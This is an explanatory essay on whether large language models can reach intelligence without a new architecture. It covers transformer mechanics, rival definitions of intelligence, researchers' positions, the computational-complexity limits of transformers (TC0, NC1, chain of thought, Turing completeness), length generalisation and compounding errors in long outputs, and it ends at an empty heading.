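# Whether large language models can become intelligent without a new architecture

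## What language models are and what is claimed about them

A large language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and estimates what text comes next. Such networks drive most of the AI systems in wide use in 2026, from chatbots to agents that write software. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis working with Claude, a model from Anthropic, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Several well-known researchers still hold that language models are not intelligent and that the approach will never produce intelligence. Judging that view requires some knowledge of how the models work and a definition of "intelligent". People on each side often define the word differently without saying so.

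### From a sentence to a probability

Before a language model processes the unfinished sentence "Three boxes of twelve eggs hold", a small program cuts it into tokens, the units of text that the model reads and writes, which are usually words or parts of words. If each word here is one token, there are six. Every token has an entry in a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, and every entry points to a vector, a long list of numbers whose values come from training. The vector for "twelve" starts out the same in every sentence, so the network then has to account for the context.

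Most language models do this with a transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer starts with attention, which updates each position in the text using information from the earlier ones. The network computes three vectors for each position, called the query, the key and the value. To update the position of "hold", it multiplies that position's query with the key of every position up to and including "hold", which gives one score for each. It scales the scores, converts them into weights that sum to one, and adds up the value vectors in proportion to those weights. In a well-trained model, "Three" and "twelve" may get large weights because the next word depends on them, while "of" gets little. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The next layer repeats both steps on the result.

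After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "hold" into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose only three candidates matter, and the network scores "36" at 5, "thirty" at 4 and "about" at 1. The exponentials of these scores are 148.4, 54.6 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 72%, 27% and 1%. The surrounding software picks a token, often at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The same loop produces essays and computer programs. Researchers call it autoregressive, meaning that each token depends on those before it.

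### From predictor to product

The network starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, so its first predictions are random. During pretraining, the training software shows the network real text and computes a penalty from the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the next token was "36" and the network gave it a probability of 72%, the penalty is −ln 0.72, or about 0.33. At 1%, the penalty would be about 4.6. The average penalty over many tokens is called the log-perplexity, and the software repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says in *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026) that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

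A pretrained model continues text, so it does not always answer a question. Given "Three boxes of twelve eggs hold how many eggs?", it may produce another exercise, as if continuing a school worksheet. Developers therefore fine-tune the model by training it further on sample dialogues in which questions get answers, and on people's ratings of its replies. They then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a task many times and a program called a checker decides whether each output is right. For the egg question, the checker accepts attempts that end in 36. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 overview from the AI news site Transformer, credits this stage with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding, but says that most of what the models know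 still comes from pretraining.

Two further aids help a model in use without changing its weights. One is the chain of thought, intermediate text that the model writes before its answer. It might write "12 + 12 = 24, 24 + 12 = 36", and attention can read the 24 back for the second sum. The other is tool use. The model writes a request for a calculator, and the software around it, called the harness, runs the calculation and pastes in the result. A final answer of "36" may therefore have come from recall, written steps or a calculator, and it looks the same in all three cases. Much of the dispute about intelligence is about which of these happened.

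### Three claims inside "dead end"

The phrase belongs above all to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was chief AI scientist at Meta until 2025. Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026) relays the interview in which he told the Financial Times that language models are a dead end on the way to superintelligence. Used this way, the phrase packs together three claims:

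- Present models are not intelligent.
- More of the same (data, computing power, reinforcement learning) will not make them so.
- Intelligence requires a different architecture, meaning a different fixed design of the network.

Many people at the leading laboratories accept that present models are not intelligent but reject the other two claims. Someone can also believe that more of the same will fall short and still expect a new way of training the same transformer to be enough. The claim that a new architecture is needed is much the strongest. If it is true, the other two follow, at least if "intelligent" means the same thing in all three, but they do not establish it without further argument. When a 2026 model fails at a task, that is evidence about the model, and more evidence is needed to show that the transformer caused the failure rather than the data or the training.

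LeCun's claims also refer to different levels of intelligence. In the Financial Times, he was talking about superintelligence. In *AI for the Real World*, the investor Gamble asked him whether these models would reach human-level intelligence, and he answered "Absolutely no". He also denied that they are intelligent now. A system could meet one of these three standards without meeting the others.

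The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone told the news site Transformer that language models might fall short of general intelligence and yet become good enough at research to invent their own replacement. The claim that general intelligence requires a new architecture would then be true, but it would matter less than its supporters suppose. Marblestone does not expect this soon.

### Rival meanings of "intelligent"

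The broadest definition comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. For Legg and Hutter (2005), in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ that gives rewards. V is the agent π's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. No procedure can compute K in general, so in practice people use collections of tasks instead.

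Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to people, dogs and chatbots alike, whatever their senses or hardware, so it depends on how broadly an agent succeeds and not on its inner design. The Riemann proof counts as one achievement among very many possible ones, and Understanding AI allows that models might solve the hardest mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that LeCun responded to the proof on 22 November by pointing out that no car yet drives itself in all conditions and that no robot comes close to an eight-year-old. He called the result "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". This is a fair objection about breadth, but a weaker one against language models in particular, since other kinds of network do most of the driving in self-driving cars.

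François Chollet, who created the software library Keras, thinks that measuring performance is the wrong way to judge intelligence. A system with unlimited practice or enough built-in knowledge can be highly skilled at any task and still have almost no ability to handle a new one. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) therefore treats skill as the output of intelligence, and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, the amount of experience it had and how far the tasks lie from that experience. On this view, a correct answer about the eggs is not evidence of intelligence unless we know how many similar sums the system saw first. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use unfamiliar puzzles to try to measure what matters on this view, which is how much experience a system needs for each new skill.

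Comparisons of this kind depend on what counts as experience. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, so a model trained on ten trillion has had 50,000 times as much. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large model. He uses the figure to argue that text alone gives a model too little to learn from, but it also removes most of the efficiency gap between the child and the model, at least in raw bytes. His remark that a seventeen-year-old learns to drive in 20 hours raises the same problem. One reader replied, according to NDTV, that the driver had 17 years of training beforehand. Chollet's definition addresses that objection by requiring a correction for prior knowledge, though there is no agreed way to calculate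 one for a teenager.

Others hold that intelligence, or at least understanding, depends on something inside the system that behaviour alone cannot establish. The best-known argument for this view came from the philosopher John Searle in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. Questions in Chinese come in on slips of paper, and the person matches the characters against the rules and passes out correct answers in Chinese. To people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but the person inside does not. Searle concluded that running a program is never sufficient for understanding. The usual reply is that the whole system of person, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and still understand none of it. His argument applies to every computer program, including LeCun's proposed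 replacement for language models, so neither better test scores nor a new architecture would answer it.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every conversation that could take place within an hour, and answers only by looking up the conversation so far. Its behaviour would pass for a person's, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent. Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers, so some programs could be intelligent and others not. In 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, applied a loose version of this argument to language models in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*. The objection can be illustrated with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, which covers three boxes of twelve eggs but not thirteen boxes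 of fourteen. The description of language models as "stochastic parrots" is a related objection. Marcus granted that the models are not literally tables. They could not be, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible inputs of only 20 tokens, and the models have some trillions of weights. The network must therefore compute at least some of its answers. Researchers can investigate how general those computations are by testing the network on unfamiliar problems and examining its internal activity.

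LeCun's complaint that language models lack understanding has more in common with Block's objection than with Searle's. He thinks the models lack the ability to predict the consequences of an action before taking it, which experiments can look for.

Whether current systems count as generally intelligent can depend entirely on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that they already do, because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. The claim held under the performance-based definition and failed under three others, including Chollet's. The economic definition could not be applied without data on whether the systems replace workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may be out of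 date. The disagreement between definitions remains, because improving the models does not settle which quantity to measure.

### How different is "different"?

"A new architecture" can also mean several things. The mildest change keeps the network and alters the training, as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards did. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind until 2026, wants a much larger change. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build systems that learn entirely from their own experience, without imitating human data. These systems would abandon pretraining as it is done now, but they could still be transformers.

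Modified transformers are already in use. Kimi K3, an openly released model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses full attention in only a quarter of its layers. The rest use a recurrent mechanism, which carries forward a running summary of earlier tokens instead of consulting each one. If a change of this size counts as a different architecture, the claim that one is necessary is close to trivial.

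A larger step adds symbolic parts, meaning explicit rules, logic or search. Marcus has argued for such neurosymbolic hybrids for years. In spring 2026, his *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* reported a Tufts University test on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A neural network combined with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely neural robot model. On a four-block version that was new to it, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models failed. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, likewise found that a symbolic solver and a neural one did better together than either did alone. These results favour hybrids on small, well-defined puzzles. It is hard to say which systems count as hybrids, though, because a language model that sends the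 egg sum to a calculator already has a symbolic part.

LeCun and Chollet both propose full replacement. LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next and leaves out the details. He gives the example of a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall but not in which direction, so a system that has to get every pixel right wastes effort on the unpredictable part. Chollet's laboratory, Ndea, intends to replace neural networks with compact symbolic programs, according to the notes to his March 2026 interview with Y Combinator. Chollet's plan departs further from current language models, since V-JEPA 2, a video model of LeCun's type, still uses transformer layers, although it does not predict tokens.

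This explains why people who agree on the facts disagree about whether a paradigm shift has already taken place. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, counts two paradigms so far, larger pretraining runs from 2019 to 2024 and then models that reason at length while in use. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, regards the second as the real source of whatever ability models have with new problems. LeCun describes the same chains of thought as "a very, very inefficient way" of forcing a token predictor to approximate reasoning. Whether a shift has occurred also depends on whether a paradigm is defined by network design, which has changed little since 2017, or by training signal, which changed in 2024 when reward for correct answers was added to the prediction of text. A sceptic who said years ago that pretraining alone would not be enough can therefore claim to have been right,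 and so can an engineer who said that the transformer would be enough.

### Who holds which view

LeCun is the firmest critic, but he makes an exception for mathematics and coding because, he told Gamble, reasoning in those fields consists of manipulating symbols. This exception means that the Riemann proof and the models' other best results don't count against his view, which therefore depends on how the models do at physical tasks and everyday planning.

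In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, published early in 2026, Marcus urged the industry to turn to alternatives. He was more guarded in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), written after OpenAI released a large batch of new mathematical results in October. He wrote that the unreleased model behind the results might be a legitimate step toward general intelligence, or it might be a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, with no generality at all. OpenAI had not disclosed enough for anyone to tell.

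In March, Chollet said in Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* that models absorb patterns better than the human brain does but are very bad at recombining them to make sense of something new. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with Patel that a system that imitates human text has no real goal and does not learn from the consequences of what it does. His position fits awkwardly with those of the other critics, because his essay "The Bitter Lesson" is popular with the people who scale language models. It holds that general methods with more computing power beat designs modelled on human thought.

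On the other side, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote after the Riemann proof that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck" in other fields, and that models will soon automate AI research. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes him alongside Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had just called for an industry-wide cap on AI development. Pachocki was not directly addressing architecture, but his call suggests that he doesn't expect the technology to stall soon. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind made the technical case in a debate with LeCun, described in The Decoder's *The case against predicting tokens to build AGI*. Brown argued that simple rules, such as those of evolution, can produce great complexity at scale, and said he saw no sign of saturation.

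Nearly everyone in this debate has money at stake. LeCun's and Silver's companies have each raised more than $1 billion on the premise that large language models are not enough, Gamble's firm has invested in LeCun's, and the laboratories have spent far more on the opposite premise. But the laboratories are less certain than their spending suggests. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures.

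## What a transformer can compute

One argument for a new architecture is mathematical. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on what the layers below it have produced. If a problem takes a thousand steps that each depend on the one before, a network with a hundred layers cannot do one step per layer. It needs a shortcut or more than one pass. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, have worked out fairly precisely which problems have such a shortcut, although part of the answer rests on an unproved conjecture.

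### Tracking a ball under five cups

Five cups stand in a row at places 1 to 5, with a ball under the cup at place 3. Someone swaps the cups at places 1 and 3, then those at 3 and 5, then 1 and 4, then 2 and 4. The first swap moves the ball to place 1, the second leaves it there, the third moves it to 4, and the fourth moves it to 2. Tracking the ball this way takes one step per swap, and no step can begin before the previous one ends.

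Several people working together could finish sooner, because they can combine swaps without knowing where the ball is. One person works out what the first two swaps do to every place, while another does the same for the last two. Then they join the results:

| Starting place | First pair of swaps sends it to | Second pair sends it to | All four send it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
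| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The third row gives the ball's final place, 2, as before. Four swaps take two rounds of combining, 1,024 swaps take ten, and about a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps, so it increases slowly but without limit.

With only two cups, a circuit can find the ball faster by counting all the swaps at once, because the ball ends where it started if the number of swaps is even. More elaborate counting tricks work for three and four cups because those shuffles can be broken down into simpler operations whose order does not matter. For algebraic reasons, shuffles of five cups cannot be broken down this way.

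### The limit on a single pass

To turn this into a theorem, computer scientists compare the transformer with an idealised circuit of threshold gates, each of which takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if enough of them are on. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), a paper on constraints in brains and machines, defines two relevant classes of problems. TC0 is the class that threshold circuits can solve with constant depth and polynomial size, meaning that the number of layers stays the same however long the input is, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NC1 is the class for circuits whose gates have two inputs and whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The rounds of combining in the cups example fit the definition of NC1.

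In 1989 David Barrington proved that finding the combined effect of a sequence of shuffles of five objects is complete for NC1, so every problem in the class can be rewritten as a list of shuffles. For example, a logical formula becomes a list that returns one chosen object to its starting place if the formula is false and leaves it somewhere else if the formula is true. If constant-depth threshold circuits could track that object through lists of any length, they could solve everything in NC1.

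William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC0. They assumed that the network has a fixed number of layers and that the precision of its numbers, in bits, grows at most logarithmically with the length of the input. Without some assumption about precision the bound would fail, because a single number with unlimited digits could store the whole input. The bound holds because attention and the feed-forward step both consist mainly of multiplying numbers and adding up long lists of them, which a few layers of threshold gates can do for a list of any length. A network with a hundred layers might need a thousand layers of gates, but that number does not grow with the input.

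So if TC0 and NC1 are different classes, no transformer can track the ball in a single pass through shuffles of every length. But a network that did one round of combining per layer could in principle track it through 2^100 swaps with a hundred layers, far more swaps than anyone could write down. The theorem therefore does not explain why an actual model loses the ball after 50 swaps when it works without writing anything. Training may not have found the method of combining pairs, or the network may be too narrow to carry all the intermediate tables.

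TC0 is also a larger class than the phrase "constant depth" suggests, since threshold circuits of constant depth can add, multiply and divide long numbers, sort lists and check whether nested brackets match. The TC0 bound therefore does not support the claim in the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that a transformer of fixed depth cannot handle multi-digit addition or nested languages. The survey also cites low scores on hard combinatorics as signs of a barrier, including 23.44% for Gemini 3 Pro on the MathArena Apex test. These scores are poor evidence for the TC0 bound, because the theorem covers a single pass and models that reason at length make thousands of passes before they answer.

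### Whether the conjecture is still open

Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but such beliefs are weaker evidence than they used to be. In 2026 AI systems overturned one of the field's widely held assumptions and settled several of its oldest questions. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm from OpenAI that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (Root.cz, 2026) reports that on 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic independently published computer-checked proofs of Valiant's 1979 conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem.

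Another result appeared a day later in an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), researchers outside the company noticed it, and OpenAI had apparently missed its significance. The model proved that general circuits for checking whether all the items in a list are different, a problem called element distinctness, need more gates than any fixed multiple of the list's length. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* gives the bound as n(log n)^a gates for some positive constant a. Nobody had proved faster-than-linear growth for a comparable problem since the early 1970s.

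None of this separates TC0 from NC1. Valiant's conjecture is about computing polynomials with addition and multiplication, and it involves much larger classes. The new bound for element distinctness cannot help directly either, because that problem is in TC0, since a shallow circuit can compare every pair of items at the same time. A separation would require some problem in NC1 for which constant-depth threshold circuits need more gates than any power of n. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) recounts how an OpenAI paper broke a forty-year-old barrier for three-layer circuits of AND and OR gates. Those circuits, however, are weaker than threshold circuits.

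Whether TC0 and NC1 differ still seems to be an open question. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) described proving the required kind of bounds for TC0 as a central open problem. In November, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) cited a lower bound of only about n^1.5 gates for three-layer threshold circuits with weights of limited size, far below what a separation would need. The gap may be narrower than it looks, because Chen and Tell (2018) proved in *Bootstrapping Results for Threshold Circuits “Just Beyond” Known Lower Bounds* that slightly stronger bounds would be enough. The classes differ if certain NC1-complete problems need n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires at depth d, for every c above 1 and all sufficiently large d. Known bounds have roughly this form, but their exponent is slightly too small.

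### What writing things down adds

The obstacle disappears once the model can write down the place after each swap, which in this example gives 1, 1, 4 and 2. To produce each number, the network finds the next swap in the list, looks up the last place it wrote and applies the swap to it, which takes the same small amount of work every time. A thousand swaps take a thousand passes through the network. Each pass starts from the text the previous one left, so the number of dependent steps grows with the length of the text.

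Yuan and colleagues found that written steps help only modestly if their number grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but that if it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can recognise every regular language. Regular languages are the problems that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input from left to right. Tracking the ball is one of these problems, with one state for each place. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that T written steps allow a constant-depth transformer to simulate any Boolean circuit with T gates.

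The best-known result, from Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), is that a transformer given a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. This class, P, includes finding shortest routes, solving systems of linear equations and most problems that have a practical algorithm. Limited depth is therefore no longer a reason to think models that reason at length cannot solve such problems.

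A conventional processor follows the ball with one table look-up per swap, while a large language model performs many billions of multiplications to write one digit. LeCun's complaint that chains of thought are an inefficient way to reason is fair here. A model with a code tool can avoid most of this computation by writing a short loop and having the harness run it.

### Turing completeness and its idealisations

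Some theorists have considered computations that take longer than polynomial time. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite set of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. Turing machines can compute anything that ordinary programs can, so a system that can imitate every Turing machine can in principle compute anything computable. Such a system is called Turing complete.

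Several recent proofs establish this for transformers with chain of thought, under different idealised assumptions. Ruizhong Qiu and colleagues (2025) showed that one transformer of fixed size can run any program described in its prompt, with a written trace about as long as the program's running time. Qian Li and Yuyi Wang (2025) held the network's size and precision constant and let its context window, the stretch of text it can attend to, grow with the memory the computation needs. Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked with the softmax attention that real models use. But Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) point out in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that this construction needs a special position encoding that nobody has yet used to train a language model.

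*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, seems to contradict all of this. It proves that a single fixed transformer with finite precision is not Turing complete, even with chain of thought. The proof uses inputs that repeat one passage, such as 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, where each added repetition changes the right answer. Because a finite-precision network rounds its numbers, the codes that mark positions eventually repeat and the smallest attention weights become zero. Past some length the output stops changing, so it must be wrong for nearly all longer sums.

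The two sets of results make different assumptions about what can grow with the length of the input. Many of the positive proofs use more precision for longer inputs, or a different network for each maximum length. Qiao and colleagues require one fixed network to give correct answers at every length. A laptop is not Turing complete by that standard either, because its memory is finite. Qiao and colleagues also show that an agent that runs finite-precision transformers in a loop, with an external memory and simple tools, can simulate any Turing machine.

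They extend the negative result to networks with unlimited precision, if the network has to prefer the right token by some fixed margin. In a network with L layers and an input of n tokens, changing one earlier token can alter the output by at most

C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C depends on the network. For very long inputs this approaches zero, so a single changed digit can no longer affect the answer enough. How long is "very long"? With 60 layers, and leaving C aside, the expression does not fall below 1 until n reaches roughly 10^150 tokens. The theorem is correct about unlimited inputs, but it has no bearing on a model reading a million tokens.

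*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit closer to practice from finite precision. A network that rounds its numbers cannot distinguish two prompts whose internal vectors are nearly the same. For a prompt of m vectors, at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) different outputs are possible, where d is the length of each vector, r bounds its size and ε is the rounding error. The number of possible texts of length n grows exponentially with n, so beyond a length proportional to m, some texts cannot be produced by any prompt of m vectors. The share of texts that can be produced then shrinks exponentially with n. Measured limits were within a factor of ten of the predicted ones across several architectures and sizes. Meyer and colleagues think this explains why models copy arbitrary strings almost perfectly up to some length and then fail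 abruptly. A harness can avoid this failure by copying the text directly instead of having the model generate it.

### What training finds

All the positive results above concern what some setting of the weights can express. They don't show whether training will find that setting, which is a harder question for defenders of the transformer. Researchers usually test this through length generalisation, by training a model on short problems and then giving it longer ones of the same kind. A person who learns to follow the cups through 30 swaps can usually follow 60 with enough patience, but transformers often fail on the longer problems even when they write out every step.

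Kraus and colleagues offer an explanation based on C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count the positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. Earlier work found that transformers tend to handle inputs longer than those they were trained on when a task has a C-RASP program, and to fail when it doesn't. Kraus and colleagues proved that, with a fixed set of symbols and standard position codes, any problem solved by a chain of thought that has a C-RASP program is already in TC0. Writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer express far more, but under these conditions success on longer inputs isn't guaranteed for the additional problems. The proof assumes an idealised learner that sees every short example and picks the simplest network that fits them all.

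Two operations cause the trouble, and the cups problem requires both. The model has to find swap number 47 in a long list where many entries look alike. When a trace records several changing values, the model also has to find the most recent entry for the value it needs. A model that learned to find entries by position at length 30 may have no reliable way to find them at length 60.

The proposed remedies change the text, not the network. The first gives every item a unique label, which Kraus and colleagues call a signpost, so that the list contains "47: swap 1 and 4" and the trace can refer to 47. The second records changes instead of current values. In the example, the ball starts at 3 and the trace reads 3 to 1, 1 to 4, 4 to 2. If the start counts as an arrival, places 1, 3 and 4 each have one arrival and one departure. Place 2 has an arrival but no departure, so the ball is there. The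 network can work this out by counting, which transformers learn well, without having to find the latest entry. Kraus and colleagues proved that, with both changes and an unlimited supply of labels, a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine in a way that extends to longer inputs. For a machine with a given number of tapes, the trace grows only in proportion to the input's length plus the running time.

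They then trained small networks, with six layers and 25 million weights, on problems of up to 30 items and tested them on problems of up to 60. One task was parity, or deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones. A plain chain of thought failed on longer strings, but recording changes worked at up to twice the training length. On shuffles of five objects, networks using only signposts worked at up to about 1.7 times the training length, and those using both remedies did better. These figures come from the three best of several training runs, so an average run would probably do worse.

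The same formats helped three pretrained models, with 7, 24 and 70 billion weights, when the researchers simply showed them examples in the prompt. The formats helped more on longer problems. Without signposts, some models did worse than random guessing on long lists because they stopped following the instructions. In a separate test, the models had to give the final values of variables in code without writing any reasoning. They did much better when comments in the code recorded each variable's old and new value. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, and 2026 models may not need the help.

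Real models have a limited supply of labels, but Kraus and colleagues note that a context window of N tokens needs at most N/2 of them, and ordinary numbers can serve as labels. Knowing what to label is harder, because a legal argument or a wedding plan lacks the obvious items and changes found in a list of swaps.

### Changing the network itself

Other researchers would rather remove the limit on depth than have the model write out intermediate steps. The most direct way is to loop the network, passing its output through the same layers as many times as the problem requires. A looped transformer can combine swaps in pairs, as in the table above, with a number of rounds that grows as the logarithm of the input's length. About twenty rounds would cover a million swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that this much depth is enough to recognize every regular language without written steps.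 In the same year, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a looped language model with 3.5 billion weights, which shows that the design works at moderate size. One drawback is that the extra reasoning takes place in vectors, which nobody can read.

A recurrent layer carries a running state from one token to the next. For the cups, the state could be a list of five numbers, with a 1 at the ball's place and 0 elsewhere. Whether the layer can follow the ball depends on how it updates this state. At each new token, a state-space model such as Mamba multiplies every entry by some factor and adds something to it. Multiplying entries separately cannot move the 1 from the third place to the first. Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that models of this type also lie within TC0, so in theory they are no better at the cups than a transformer. Layers that can mix the entries of the state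 do not have this limitation, but they are harder to train quickly on parallel hardware.

Some large published models, including Kimi K3 in 2026, combine attention with recurrence. The main appeal of these hybrids is that they need less computation on long texts. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its total work grows with the square of the text's length, while a recurrent state stays the same size. A company can adopt a hybrid for that reason alone, so its choice is weak evidence that it thinks transformers reason badly.

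Diffusion language models start from a text in which every token is hidden or scrambled and improve all of it over a number of passes, instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA, a research model with 8 billion weights, and Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion both appeared in 2025. Diffusion models can be fast because they need fewer passes than there are tokens, but fewer passes also allow fewer steps that depend on earlier ones. To write, in 20 passes, the ball's place after each of 1,000 swaps, such a model would have to learn something like the method of combining pairs.

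OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the layer designs of their models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the strongest systems of 2026 are plain transformers, hybrids or looped networks. Their successes and failures therefore cannot settle how far the 2017 transformer design alone can go.

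## Whether errors build up in long outputs

Writing out intermediate steps gets round the limit on a single pass, but every written step is also a chance to go wrong. A model that tracks the ball under the cups and writes 4 where it should have written 1 will apply the next swap to the wrong cup. LeCun's best-known argument against language models turns this worry into a formula. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, whatever came before it, and no later token can bring the answer back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

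P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 0.001, the probability of a correct answer falls to 50% after about 700 tokens and to about 0.005% (0.999^10,000) after 10,000 tokens.

The algebra is right, but reasoning models often reach correct answers after chains of thought longer than that. For the formula to give even a 50% chance of a correct answer at 10,000 tokens, a model could make a fatal error only about once every 14,000 tokens. Either models are that accurate, or their errors are not both independent and permanent. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, treats this as a question for experiment and thinks the useful comparison is between models with and without a checker. The formula also isn't specific to tokens. The kind of system LeCun proposes would plan by predicting each future state from the previous one, and errors can build up in that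 sequence too.

### Errors that can be repaired

The assumption of permanence does most of the work. Suppose instead that a model in a correct state makes an error with probability e at each step, and that a model in a wrong state repairs the error with probability r. In the long run the two flows balance, so the share of steps spent in a correct state is

r / (e + r)

With e = 0.001 and r = 0.02, this is about 95%, and it stays there however long the output gets. A more cautious version assumes that one error in a hundred is permanent and that the model can repair the rest. The table gives the probability that the last step is correct.

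| Length in tokens | No repair | All errors repairable | 1 error in 100 permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 96% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 95% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 95% | 87% |
| 1,000,000 | effectively 0 | 95% | 0.007% |

LeCun's exponential decline returns in the last column, but it takes about a hundred times as many tokens. His argument therefore still holds for errors the model never catches, and its practical importance depends on how rare those errors are.

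Repair also helps some kinds of output more than others. With these numbers, a 10,000-token text contains nine or ten stretches of error, each about 50 tokens long. They do no harm in a chain of thought, where only the final answer counts. But in a proof or a program every line must be correct, so the model has to go back and fix the faulty ones.

Models can correct some of their own errors. When DeepSeek trained its R1 model by reinforcement learning in 2025, the model began to interrupt its own reasoning, often with the word "wait", and rework earlier steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that newer agents adapt to their mistakes better than older ones, but still struggle when the environment gives no clear feedback.

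Models do worse without such feedback. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to school mathematics problems, without telling it which were wrong. After two rounds its accuracy had fallen from 95.5% to 89%, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Akshit Sinha and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum over many turns, and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Using larger models did not reduce this effect. Errors therefore made further errors more likely, which is worse than the independence LeCun's formula assumes. Models that reasoned at length before each answer did not show the effect. Both training and feedback can therefore raise the repair rate r, so it is not a fixed property of the transformer.

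### How errors grow with length

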